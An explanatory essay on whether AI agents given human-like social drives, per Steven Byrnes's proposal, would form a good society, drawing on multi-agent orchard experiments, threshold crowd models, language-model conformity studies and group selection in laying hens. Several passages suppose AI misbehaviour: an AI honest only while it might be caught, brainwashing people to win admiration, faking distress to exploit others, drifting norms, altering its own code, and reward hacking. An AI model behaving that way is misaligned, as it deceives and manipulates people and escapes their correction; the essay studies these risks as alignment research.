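# Testing in advance whether agents with designed social drives will form the intended society

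## From an agent's drives to a society: what has to be checked

Designers can give artificial agents drives that respond to other agents, such as sympathy, guilt, envy or a wish for approval. They hope that agents with these drives will form a good society when they live and work together, for example one that shares its resources fairly or does not empty its fishery. The intended society is the set of measurable properties the designers want the whole group to have, each with a tolerance.

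Designers cannot easily tell before release whether their agents will form the intended society. They can watch a limited number of agents for a limited time, but they want to know how a larger group will behave over a longer period in untested settings. Predicting this from the drives they wrote and the behavior they observed takes several steps of reasoning, any one of which can fail even if the others hold. The terms for describing these steps come from reinforcement learning, systems engineering and the sociology of crowds.

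### Reward functions, social drives and learned motives

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each moment, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. In a game about picking apples, the whole rule might be one point per apple. The agent has to learn where the apples grow and how to reach them.

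A social drive is a built-in part of an agent's reward or design that responds to other agents. Suppose an agent earns one point for each apple it eats and half a point for each apple its neighbour eats. The half point acts as a crude form of sympathy. If the designer instead subtracts half a point whenever the neighbour has more apples, the penalty acts as a crude form of envy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes giving AI systems counterparts of human social drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he treats the human brain's innate drives as roughly equivalent to a reward function and says that some of them contribute to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness.

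A learned motive is what an agent comes to want once its drives have combined with its experience. Byrnes calls this a "desire" and defines it in *Social drives 1* (2025) as a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. On his account, the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on how agents acquire values from social feedback, similarly says that people need some innate motivation to acquire a value, but that learning must still play a substantial part in what they find rewarding.

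An engineer checking a design can read an agent's drive in the code but not its motive, because the motive does not exist until the agent has had some experience. Two agents with the same drive may end up wanting different things because they encountered different situations.

### Measuring a society

A society-level property is a measurable fact about the whole group, such as its total welfare or whether a shared resource survives. For a single learning agent, total reward is usually an adequate measure. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found that no single number was adequate for a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they used four measures.

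Their agents pick apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game resets. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 time steps. The situation is a social dilemma: each agent gains by picking quickly, but all of them lose if all do so. Take N agents playing for T time steps, and let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i. The four measures, each averaged over repeated games, are:

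- Efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T. This is the reward that the whole group collects per time step.
- Equality = 1 − D / (2N × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)), where D adds up the gap between Rᵢ and Rⱼ over every ordered pair of agents. The subtracted term is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Equal shares give 1. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, the value is 1/12.
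- Sustainability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards. A group that strips the orchard early and then finds nothing scores low.
- Peace = (N × T − Z) / T, where Z counts the time steps that agents spend out of play, added up over all agents. The result is the average number of agents in play at any moment.

The measures can move in opposite directions. For about the first 900 games of training, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. Then they became so good at picking that they emptied the orchard roughly halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their old level. Peace declined over the same period because the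 agents had learned to shoot one another out of play, which left fewer pickers at any one time and gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in a comparable experiment, the agents learned to behave much less sustainably.

Perolat and colleagues call their model reductionist, and it is not a forecast about real fisheries. But it shows that a designer who asks only for efficiency and sustainability may get them through permanent conflict. A usable description of the intended society therefore has to name several properties and state how far each may fall short of its target.

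### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verifying a finished product and validating it. NASA's systems engineering guidance defines verification as showing that the product conforms to its specified requirements, and validation as showing that it does what the customer intended in the environment where it is used. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI, describing verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as the question "did I build the right system?"

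Verifying a society of agents means measuring the group and comparing the results with the stated tolerances, while validating it means asking whether people want a society that meets those tolerances. Twelve agents with one apple each have perfect equality, so a group on the edge of starvation could meet a specification that covers only equality. The late phase of the orchard game shows the same problem, since that group would meet a specification that didn't require peace.

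An agent can still go wrong even when a mathematical proof about its behaviour is valid. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. But φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may itself be a mistake. For example, if a cleaning robot's requirement counts the dirt it picks up, the robot can meet it by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ captures what people want, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

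### Granovetter's crowd

Even if designers have a sound specification and know exactly what every agent wants, they still need a way to predict the outcome from those wants. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how easily this prediction can go wrong. The paper models decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does.

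In a square of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, while the number of rioters has dropped from 100 to 1. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

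In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter used this rule to test less artificial crowds. He took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

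He also drew crowds of 100 at random from a large city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. In 37 percent of such crowds, nobody has threshold 0, so no riot starts. In another 14 percent, exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so only one person riots. The same city can therefore produce a full riot one day and almost no rioting on another, even if its inhabitants don't change.

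Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested whether this fragility persists when agents make mistakes about their own thresholds, which Granovetter's people never do. They reran the bell-curve crowd at the critical spread and let each member act against its threshold about 3 percent of the time on average. Without errors, about a quarter of the simulated crowds mobilised almost completely and the rest failed. With errors, the crowds converged on full participation within 25 time steps, because a few accidental joiners bridged the gaps in the chain. The errors therefore made the outcome easier to predict, but this effect depended strongly on group size. Groups of 1,000 settled within ten steps, while groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. In crowds with too few instigators to start a riot, the same errors sometimes set one off, which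 made some of those outcomes harder to predict.

Macy and Evtushenko's correction weakens the knife-edge example but not Granovetter's main point, which is that the average disposition does not determine the outcome. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the spread of dispositions, the group size, the amount of error and, as Granovetter's simulations with friendship ties indicated, who pays attention to whom.

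Something similar happens with language models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of agents that all used the same model and had to choose between two opinions. At each step they told one randomly chosen agent what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, an agent's chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed one curve:

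P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. The curve is S-shaped, from the same family as the one Macy and Evtushenko used for their error-prone crowd. When β is large and h is small, a group can stay on the side its members lean against. With one model and one pair of opinions about gender, groups of 50 agents that started evenly split moved to the same side in every run. When 45 of the 50 started on the opposite side, virtually every run ended there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents using the same model ended on its preferred side from every starting point.

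De Marzo and colleagues describe the stuck groups as individually aligned agents in a misaligned collective. The experiment doesn't fully support that description, since "aligned" here means only that the agents follow their default leaning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on misaligned groups, that the studies use different notions of alignment and none establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The safer conclusion is that a leaning measured in a balanced group may not persist when the group starts out lopsided.

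### The four inferences

A designer who predicts a society from a set of drives relies on four inferences: from drive to learned motive, from motives to society, from a small or short test to a large or long one, and from test to deployment. Each of these inferences fails in some everyday cases.

Sympathy shows how the inference from drive to learned motive can fail. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that the same drive rewards both, and that people also learn to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as secretly fine. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, but the difficulty does not depend on it, because an agent can increase any reward that responds to what it perceives by changing its perception.

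In Granovetter's example of a boring lecture, everyone would like to leave, but each person waits for enough others to leave first, so the room stays full. An organiser could therefore mistake the full room for interest in the lecture. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that nobody can reliably infer the collective behaviour of software agents from the individual agents alone. Some researchers hold that the only way to predict certain systems is to run them.

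Results from a small test may not hold for a larger group. Four friends at a table can take turns speaking without a chairperson, but forty people in a room usually cannot, and those who interrupt get heard. Lee and colleagues expect the same of software agents. They describe a plausible case, which they did not test, in which a turn-taking rule that works perfectly for a few agents breaks down at scale when agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel. The orchard game gives direct evidence that a short test can also mislead. A tester who stopped after 800 games, about 100 before the collapse, would have recorded plentiful apples, high efficiency and growing peace. The only warning was the sustainability measure, which had been falling all along.

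Conditions can change between test and deployment, so the assumptions φ in the 2016 theorem may hold during the test but not afterwards. For example, a learner drives carefully during a driving test, in daylight with an examiner in the next seat, and a month later drives at night with a car full of friends. NASA's engineering rule is that a team reusing a product in a new application should verify and validate it again for the new system rather than rely on its record in the old one.

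Designers can avoid some of these inferences by putting a whole group together and measuring it, rather than deducing the society from its members' motives. They still have to argue that a larger group would behave the same way over a longer time and outside the test.

Byrnes's proposal depends first on the inference from drive to learned motive. The breeders who selected laying hens by the performance of the whole cage judged the group directly, and their results bear on the inference from motives to society. Experiments that gave learning agents envy and guilt test both inferences together. Melting Pot, a set of tests that places trained agents among unfamiliar partners, examines part of the inference from test to deployment. Populations of language models test the inference from motives to society again, this time with agents that converse. Proofs about robot swarms are attempts to make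 the same inference mathematically, and their assumptions then have to hold for real robots. The inference from small or short tests to large or long ones matters most for simulated societies. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on the inferences from motives to society and from test to deployment.

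## The proposal to give AI systems human social drives

Steven Byrnes's proposal is for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which he calls brain-like AGI. This is an artificial general intelligence that learns by the same basic methods as the human brain and keeps learning for as long as it runs. It would be a reinforcement learning agent, so its programmers would have to write its reward function.

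In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show how much depends on the few lines of code that make up a reward function. Training makes the program better at winning board games if it earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but better at losing if the programmer swaps the signs. Byrnes claims that a powerful AGI with the wrong reward function would not care whether people lived or died, and that nobody knows what the right one is. He wants to find out how the brain's innate drives lead at least some people to compassion and respect for norms, and to borrow from those drives.

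### Two paths to good motives

On what Byrnes calls the "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the AI should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and build it to want that. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, they reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human morality, install all but the ones they dislike, and let the AI form its own motives from experience. They cannot list those motives in advance, so their confidence in the AI has to come from understanding how motives arise.

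Byrnes recommends work on both paths, which designers could combine. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because people show that such drives can produce decent behaviour, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI.

Some people suggest raising an AI in a loving family instead. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that these attempts often end in serious injuries. He thinks a good upbringing works on children because they already have the drives that respond to it.

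Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy needs no special drive, because a brain that has learned to predict its own pain will also react to similar pain in others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are less alike than they seem, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. A learner that winced at other people's injuries would soon learn that those injuries don't hurt it. Designers would have to build in sympathy if Byrnes is right, but would get some without doing so if Millidge is right.

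Another commenter doubts that human instincts are the best model, because the morality that people have written down over the centuries may be better than the average person's instincts. The commenter would rather see the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, than by a randomly chosen human. But the commenter thinks some reverse-engineering of instincts such as compassion would help make an AI feel that morality as well as know it.

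### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

A programmer cannot just write "reward the AI when a friend is happy", because the AI learns its concepts of friends and happiness, and they sit somewhere in a huge store of unlabelled data. Evolution had to solve the same problem in people, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. The May 2026 version of his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which starts out random, and a Steering Subsystem, whose circuits are specified by genes. The Steering Subsystem issues the rewards, so it needs a way to identify what the learned concepts refer to.

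Suppose that Ann sees her friend Ben take a punch in the stomach. Byrnes's account of what follows has several steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving signal that Ann is attending to a person.
2. Her thought "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the thought "my stomach is getting punched", which her brain already links to a cringe. The overlap sends a weak echo of the cringe to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes describes this echo in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* and calls it a "transient empathetic simulation".
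3. A circuit combines the echo with two facts about Ann's attitude: whether she sees Ben as a friend or an enemy, and how important he seems to her.
4. The circuit issues a reward or a punishment. Because Ben is a friend in pain, Ann gets a punishment, and she gets relief if he recovers.
5. Ben's recovery, which Ann had in mind just before the relief, becomes one of her learned motives.

The reward can be written as s × a × f. The feeling that Ann senses in Ben is f, which is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. Her physiological arousal at the thought of him is a, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If Ben were her enemy, his pain would please her, because s and f would both be negative. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would set s.

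Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about Ann. If Ben is grateful to her, his good feeling is about her, and she finds it rewarding. With two attitudes and two directions of thought, Byrnes gets four kinds of reward:

| | Ben is not thinking about Ann | Ben is thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann sees Ben as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to like and admire her |
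| **Ann sees Ben as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

Ben does not have to be present for Ann to get these rewards. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes compares them to the fear of a spider. Someone who sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes stays afraid, because thinking about the spider is enough to trigger fear. Similarly, Ann gets a faint Approval Reward just from imagining that Ben can see her. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day. He thinks this habit is the source of pride, and that pride leads people to adopt the norms of those they admire as part of their self-image.

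In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI needs both friendly drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and it might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward counteracts this by leading the AI to respect what other people want. Most people, for example, would not slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, even though sympathy gives them some reason to.

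### Editing the drives and installing them

Byrnes would leave out the two enemy drives. In a January 2026 revision of the social-instinct proposal, he judged that the circuits for compassion and spite are separable, so designers could turn compassion up and spite down, possibly to zero. The simplest edit would be to keep s always positive. He thinks an AI without spite would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough.

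The edit could still have side effects. Ann senses Ben's feelings through a faint copy of them in herself, so an AI incapable of an emotion might fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, including it only during training, or finding a technical substitute. One commenter on the 2026 post suspects that friendly and hostile responses share a structure, and that a more capable AI would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. The commenter offers no evidence, but Byrnes accepts that some other kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate.

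Byrnes's reply to a reader suggests another side effect. The reader asked how Approval Reward could make anyone punish a liar before people had learned that punishing liars wins approval. Byrnes gave the example of Alice, who wants pizza and begins to treat her sister Beth as an enemy for spoiling her evening by arguing for sushi. Onlookers learn from many such scenes that anger at a person shows dislike of what the person does. Carol can then get angry at a liar to show Doris, whom she admires, that she values honesty.

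Byrnes explains the quarrel between the sisters by Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward, the two drives he would remove. If his explanation is right, a group of AIs without these drives might never start enforcing its norms on its own. The AIs could still copy enforcement from people, or work out through planning that it is worth doing, but designers who removed the drives would have to check that one of these had happened.

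To install the remaining drives, programmers have to find the AI's concepts of human emotions and label them so that the reward function can refer to them. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch people, for instance on YouTube, and then searching its network for the concepts it has formed. He thinks watching could produce Sympathy Reward, but that Approval Reward needs live people who react to the AI. Programmers could choose whose approval counts. A detailed model of human emotions would help with all of this, but Byrnes does not know how to get one soon.

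### Two arguments for safety

Byrnes describes two ways of arguing that a social-instinct AI will behave well. The easy way is to show that the AI is within the human range in every respect, because then whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard way is to explain exactly how innate drives combine with experience to form moral intuitions, and then choose drives and experiences that lead to a good result.

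He says that only the hard argument is available. An AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Researchers will probably understand only part of the brain's circuitry, and he suggests they can realistically hope to understand the 20 percent that accounts for 80 percent of social behaviour. An AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold, and he sees no clear link in people between intelligence and good aims. The hard argument depends on a theory that he compares to an unwritten textbook.

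Even a complete theory of this kind would leave open the inference from motives to society.

Tests might make up for some of the missing theory. Byrnes hopes to get some evidence from inspecting an AI's network and from sandbox tests, which run the AI in a closed environment, but he doubts that these would be enough. A commenter proposed a compromise between his two arguments. Researchers cannot experiment on real people's drives, but they could run simulated agents under many drive settings and observe the range of behaviour. They could then tune the settings until the agents stayed within acceptable limits, though they might find that no setting worked.

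Byrnes has answered a similar suggestion, that researchers search for good reward functions in simulations with many agents. If a reward function has 100 adjustable settings and every combination leads to a dangerous AI, even a clever search will find only dangerous AIs. Byrnes calls such a space of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and says theory has to supply a space that contains some good options. He agrees that researchers would still need trial and error within that space, because people at either extreme of almost any drive do badly and he could not guess the right values. His objection therefore limits the commenter's proposal but does not refute it.

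He also warns that conditions will always differ between a test and the real world. For example, an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but none for people. If the AIs in a test live only with one another, they could score well on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, and the testers would still learn nothing about how they would treat people.

The AI will also go on changing after the test. In a passage added to his proposal in January 2026, Byrnes writes that programmers can choose an AI's "childhood environment", the setting in which it first learns, but that it later learns from a world they do not control. He compares them to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He advises designers, as a first approximation, to ignore the childhood environment and ask what the AI's drives will lead it to do after years in the real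 world. He adds that the childhood environment could still matter, because an AI could take irreversible steps early on or alter its own code, which would fix its early motives in place.

Designers could try to freeze the AI's sense of good and bad once it has passed its tests. In the 2026 post, Byrnes explains that this is also risky, because the old lessons change meaning as the AI acquires new ideas. If designers keep correcting the AI instead, new technology will eventually create situations in which their correction signals no longer match what they intended. He finds both options hard to accept but leans towards continued correction, partly because human societies already work that way.

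### What could go wrong with the drives

#### The wrong moral circle

An AI might sympathize with too few beings or too many. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People differ in whether they sympathize with creatures such as flies, and a person may start to care about bees because their friends do. *Social drives 1* also mentions avoiding sympathy by seeing a person as an automaton without real desires.

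Byrnes is hopeful that engineers can build the detectors. Ordinary machine learning can already recognise human speech, and he would tune the AI to care about people specifically. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. A commenter on the 2026 post points out that concern within a moral circle can also fade with distance. An AI might include everyone but give foreigners or political opponents so little weight that it serves only national security. A test of whether the AI cares about strangers at all would miss this, so testers would have to measure how much it cares.

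#### Niceness that depends on a balance of power

Byrnes presents this worry as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they might get caught. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a related weakness of reward functions. They can punish only the lies that are detected, so in practice they punish getting caught. Fear of exposure can make people of similar power cooperate, but a vastly more capable AI could find plans with no realistic chance of exposure. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

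The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which needs no real audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they cannot brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes adds that he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the listener would hardly mind, but happily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. When the pessimist objects that absolute power corrupts, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble.

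This is weak evidence, since it rests on one person's introspection and a debatable view of one ruler. Byrnes concludes only that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power if the AI acquires them in the right way. An AI that seeks a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. He would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion. He thinks his own dislike of confusion grew into pride in finding the truth and explaining it clearly, though he admits he is unsure how.

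#### Slow drift of norms

An AI might want both to maximise pleasure and to respect social norms. The pessimist fears that it would gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted, perhaps without meaning to. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its good conduct would notice this and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge, but a single dominant AI could plan ahead.

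The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should have a useful effect without overwhelming the AI's other motives, since an extremely strong reward leads to the heroin drips and an extremely weak one does nothing. The pessimist accepts this with fair reservations. In Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, a slight change in one setting made the outcome jump. If there were a similar jump between too little sympathy and too much, designers would have only a very narrow range of workable strengths. Byrnes concludes that norm drift is a possible failure, that designers might avoid it by finding the right balance, and that nobody yet knows what that balance is.

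#### Competition

Byrnes expects that in a world with many AIs, competitive pressure would replace "joyous, generous" ones with "ruthlessly competitive, selfish" ones. He offers no way for generous AIs to survive this competition indefinitely. In the 2026 post, he prefers to build an AI that cares about the truth and have it advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous rivals. Alternatively, an AI might prevent such rivals by itself. He expects even his preferred plan to fail, but chooses it because he thinks the others are worse.

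### One dominant AI or many

The dialogue in Byrnes's 2026 post mostly assumes a single superintelligent AI with no serious rival. Byrnes also supposes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, many others could do so within a year or two at most. The strength of his arguments depends on whether there is one such system or several.

The reply to norm drift is weakened most, because it relied on one planner who could see where the norms were heading and stop the change. A population of AIs, like human culture, would have nobody in charge. Each member might foresee the drift and still be unable to prevent it, like the audience at Granovetter's boring lecture.

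The worry about power is less serious between AIs of similar ability, because they could catch and shame one another. Even the pessimist expects cooperation under that condition. But people would remain the weaker party, and their disapproval might count for little. Designers would also have to decide whether AIs should care about one another's approval. AIs that do may settle on norms that people dislike, but without that concern, nothing in Approval Reward encourages them to treat one another well.

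Sympathy can also have odd effects in a group. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that someone can manipulate anyone who cares about their feelings by faking those feelings, so a selfish AI could exploit a sympathetic one by acting distressed. He also explains why people who help a little often get more blame than people who stay away. Observers judge how kind people are by how they treat someone in trouble, so a person who helps halfway looks cold, while one who stays away gives observers nothing to judge. If AIs judged one another by the same rule, each would have a reason to avoid those in need, even though all of them had the drive to help.

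Continual learning adds to the difficulty, because each AI would learn partly from dealing with other AIs in the real world. If selfish behaviour succeeded in those dealings, a generous AI could learn some of it without any change to its reward function. Commercial competition would also push towards selfishness, since developers could copy the systems that won the most business and drop the rest.

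## Laying hens selected by the performance of the whole cage

Developers who copied the AI systems that won the most business would be selecting on individual results, as livestock breeders have long done by breeding from the animals with the best records. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) explain in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* that breeding this way has raised the number of eggs that hens lay, but can fail when an animal's record depends on how its companions behave.

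Hens in groups sometimes peck one another's feathers, which can lead to cannibalism. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites crossbred flocks with intact beaks in which 22 to 37 percent of hens died. Among hens of the same crosses with trimmed beaks, 2 to 3 percent had died by the end of the laying period. A breeder who keeps the survivors of an untrimmed flock may be keeping the birds that did the pecking.

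### Muir's experiment

William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole cages instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. He put hens with the same father together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family as a unit. A hen could breed only if her family did well, however many or few eggs she laid herself.

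The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen housed, which counts every hen Muir put in a cage, including those that died, rose from 91 to 237. Since survival roughly doubled while the daily laying rate rose by about a third, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hens, most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

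Survival improved faster than Muir expected, with most of the gain coming by the third generation. The laying rate was still rising by 4 percent per generation.

Muir also kept an unselected control line, with about as many breeding birds, housed one to a cage. In the sixth generation, 9.1 percent of these hens died. The selected hens, which lived in groups, were therefore dying no more often than unselected hens that had no cagemates to peck them. Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would probably not save any more of them.

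This control does not show how unselected hens would have fared in group cages in the same year, so better conditions could account for part of the fall from 68 percent. A comparison in the seventh generation partly addresses this. When selected, control and commercial hens all lived in group cages, the selected hens had significantly better plumage, according to Ellen and colleagues.

### Direct and social effects

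The theory behind this kind of selection predates the experiment. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, modelled an animal's genes as having a direct effect on its own performance and "associate" effects on the rest of its group. Geneticists now usually call associate effects social or indirect genetic effects.

Suppose that n hens share a cage. Let D be the effect of a hen's genes on her own egg count and S their effect on the egg count of each companion. What the breeder records for hen i is:

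Pᵢ = Dᵢ + (the sum of S over her n − 1 companions) + non-genetic effects

The record includes what her companions' genes do to her but leaves out what hers do to them. Her total breeding value counts her own effects wherever they fall:

Total breeding value = D + (n − 1) × S

A hen in a cage of nine might lay 10 more eggs than average but cause each of her eight companions to lay 2 fewer. Her total breeding value is 10 + 8 × (−2) = −6, so the cage would produce six more eggs with an average hen in her place, even though her own record is one of the best in the cage. Another hen might lay 2 fewer eggs than average but cause each companion to lay 1 more. Her total breeding value is −2 + 8 × 1 = +6, but selection on individual records favours the first hen.

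Whether it harms the flock as a whole depends on how D and S go together across the population. If cage-mates are unrelated, the average moves in the direction given by the sign of

Var(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S)

where Var(D) is the variance of the direct effects and Cov(D, S) is their covariance with the social effects. In cages of nine, the expression turns negative when each extra egg of direct merit costs every companion more than an eighth of an egg on average. The breeder then selects for more eggs and gets fewer.

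If a hen's companions are her sisters, they share many of her genes, so a hen from a family of peckers lives among peckers, and her own record reflects the harm they do. Selecting whole groups also takes this harm into account. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007), in *Multilevel selection 1*, derived a general theory in which selection among groups always moves the average in the intended direction, while selection among individuals may move it the opposite way.

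Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from real flocks to calculate the expected change in survival per generation. These are their predictions for crossbred hens, in days:

| Cage-mates | Selecting individuals | Selecting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 | +10.5 |
| Half-sisters | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Full sisters | +8.1 | +24.1 |

In purebred hens, the estimated covariance between direct and social effects was positive, so individual selection with unrelated cage-mates should work as well as group selection (a predicted gain of 9.7 days against 9.6). A breeder cannot guess the sign of this covariance from the behaviour. Among mink, animals that bite more also get bitten more, whereas the crossbred hens that lived longest tended to shorten their cage-mates' lives.

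In experiments with flour beetles, selecting individuals for a larger population led to a smaller one in the next generation, a reversal that the theory allows. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises a later experiment in which Muir bred two lines of Japanese quail for body weight while restricting their access to food. The line selected on total breeding value gained about half a gram per hatch. The line selected on direct effects alone gained no weight, and more of its birds died over time.

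In a second quail experiment, breeding results depended heavily on whether the birds lived with relatives. Muir's team used the same standard statistical method on birds in family groups and on birds in groups of unrelated individuals. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family groups, by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle against 0.13, and mortality was lower, at 6.6 percent against 8.5.

### The selected hens alone, in pairs and in groups

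Muir did not need to specify a drive, such as a dislike of pecking, or even know which birds pecked. He counted deaths and eggs and let breeding change whatever traits affected them. Some researchers have likewise let the rewards of learning agents evolve instead of writing them by hand.

Breeders can also select on behaviour directly. One team selected for fewer bouts of feather pecking and had significantly reduced them after three generations. But watching hens takes too long for a commercial programme, and counting pecks doesn't measure inherited differences in how easily a hen becomes a victim.

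In a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) studied how the hens' behaviour had changed after seven generations of Muir's programme. They compared the selected hens with the control stock they came from and with a commercial strain, housed alone and in cages of twelve. In the cages of twelve, the selected hens had fewer aggressive encounters than the control hens, and the commercial hens had the most.

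Tests on fewer birds did not reveal the difference. Young adult hens living alone behaved much the same regardless of stock. In pair contests, selected and control hens did not differ, while selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. The pair contests alone would have given no reason to expect a more peaceful cage. This is direct evidence that testing individuals or pairs can give the wrong idea of how a group will behave.

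Muir took the hens' better survival as proof that their well-being had improved, and it surely had for those that would otherwise have been pecked to death. But Craig and Muir found that hens were more fearful in cages of twelve than alone, and that the selected and control stocks usually did not differ in fearfulness. Muir's programme met its targets for deaths and eggs, but it did not establish whether life in the cage was good.

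### Trials where the gain was smaller or missing

Later breeders had to work under commercial conditions and got less dramatic results. Ellen and colleagues describe a six-generation programme within a breeding company that housed its breeding candidates individually. The researchers selected candidates by how long their relatives survived in family cages. Survival data come late in a hen's life, so the company had to mate birds before it had much of the data, which weakened the selection.

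In the first generation, the line bred for long survival outlived an unselected control by 13 days. In the fifth, it died 12 days sooner than the control, and in the sixth it lived 19 days longer. In all three generations, it outlived a line bred for short survival by 26 to 29 days. Ellen and colleagues judged that the differences agreed with theory on average, and took the unevenness as a sign that cannibalism depends strongly on conditions such as light, climate and crowding. Birds of the same generation at two locations differed by 20 percent in survival. Batches that hatched in different weeks differed by 18 percent even in the same environment.

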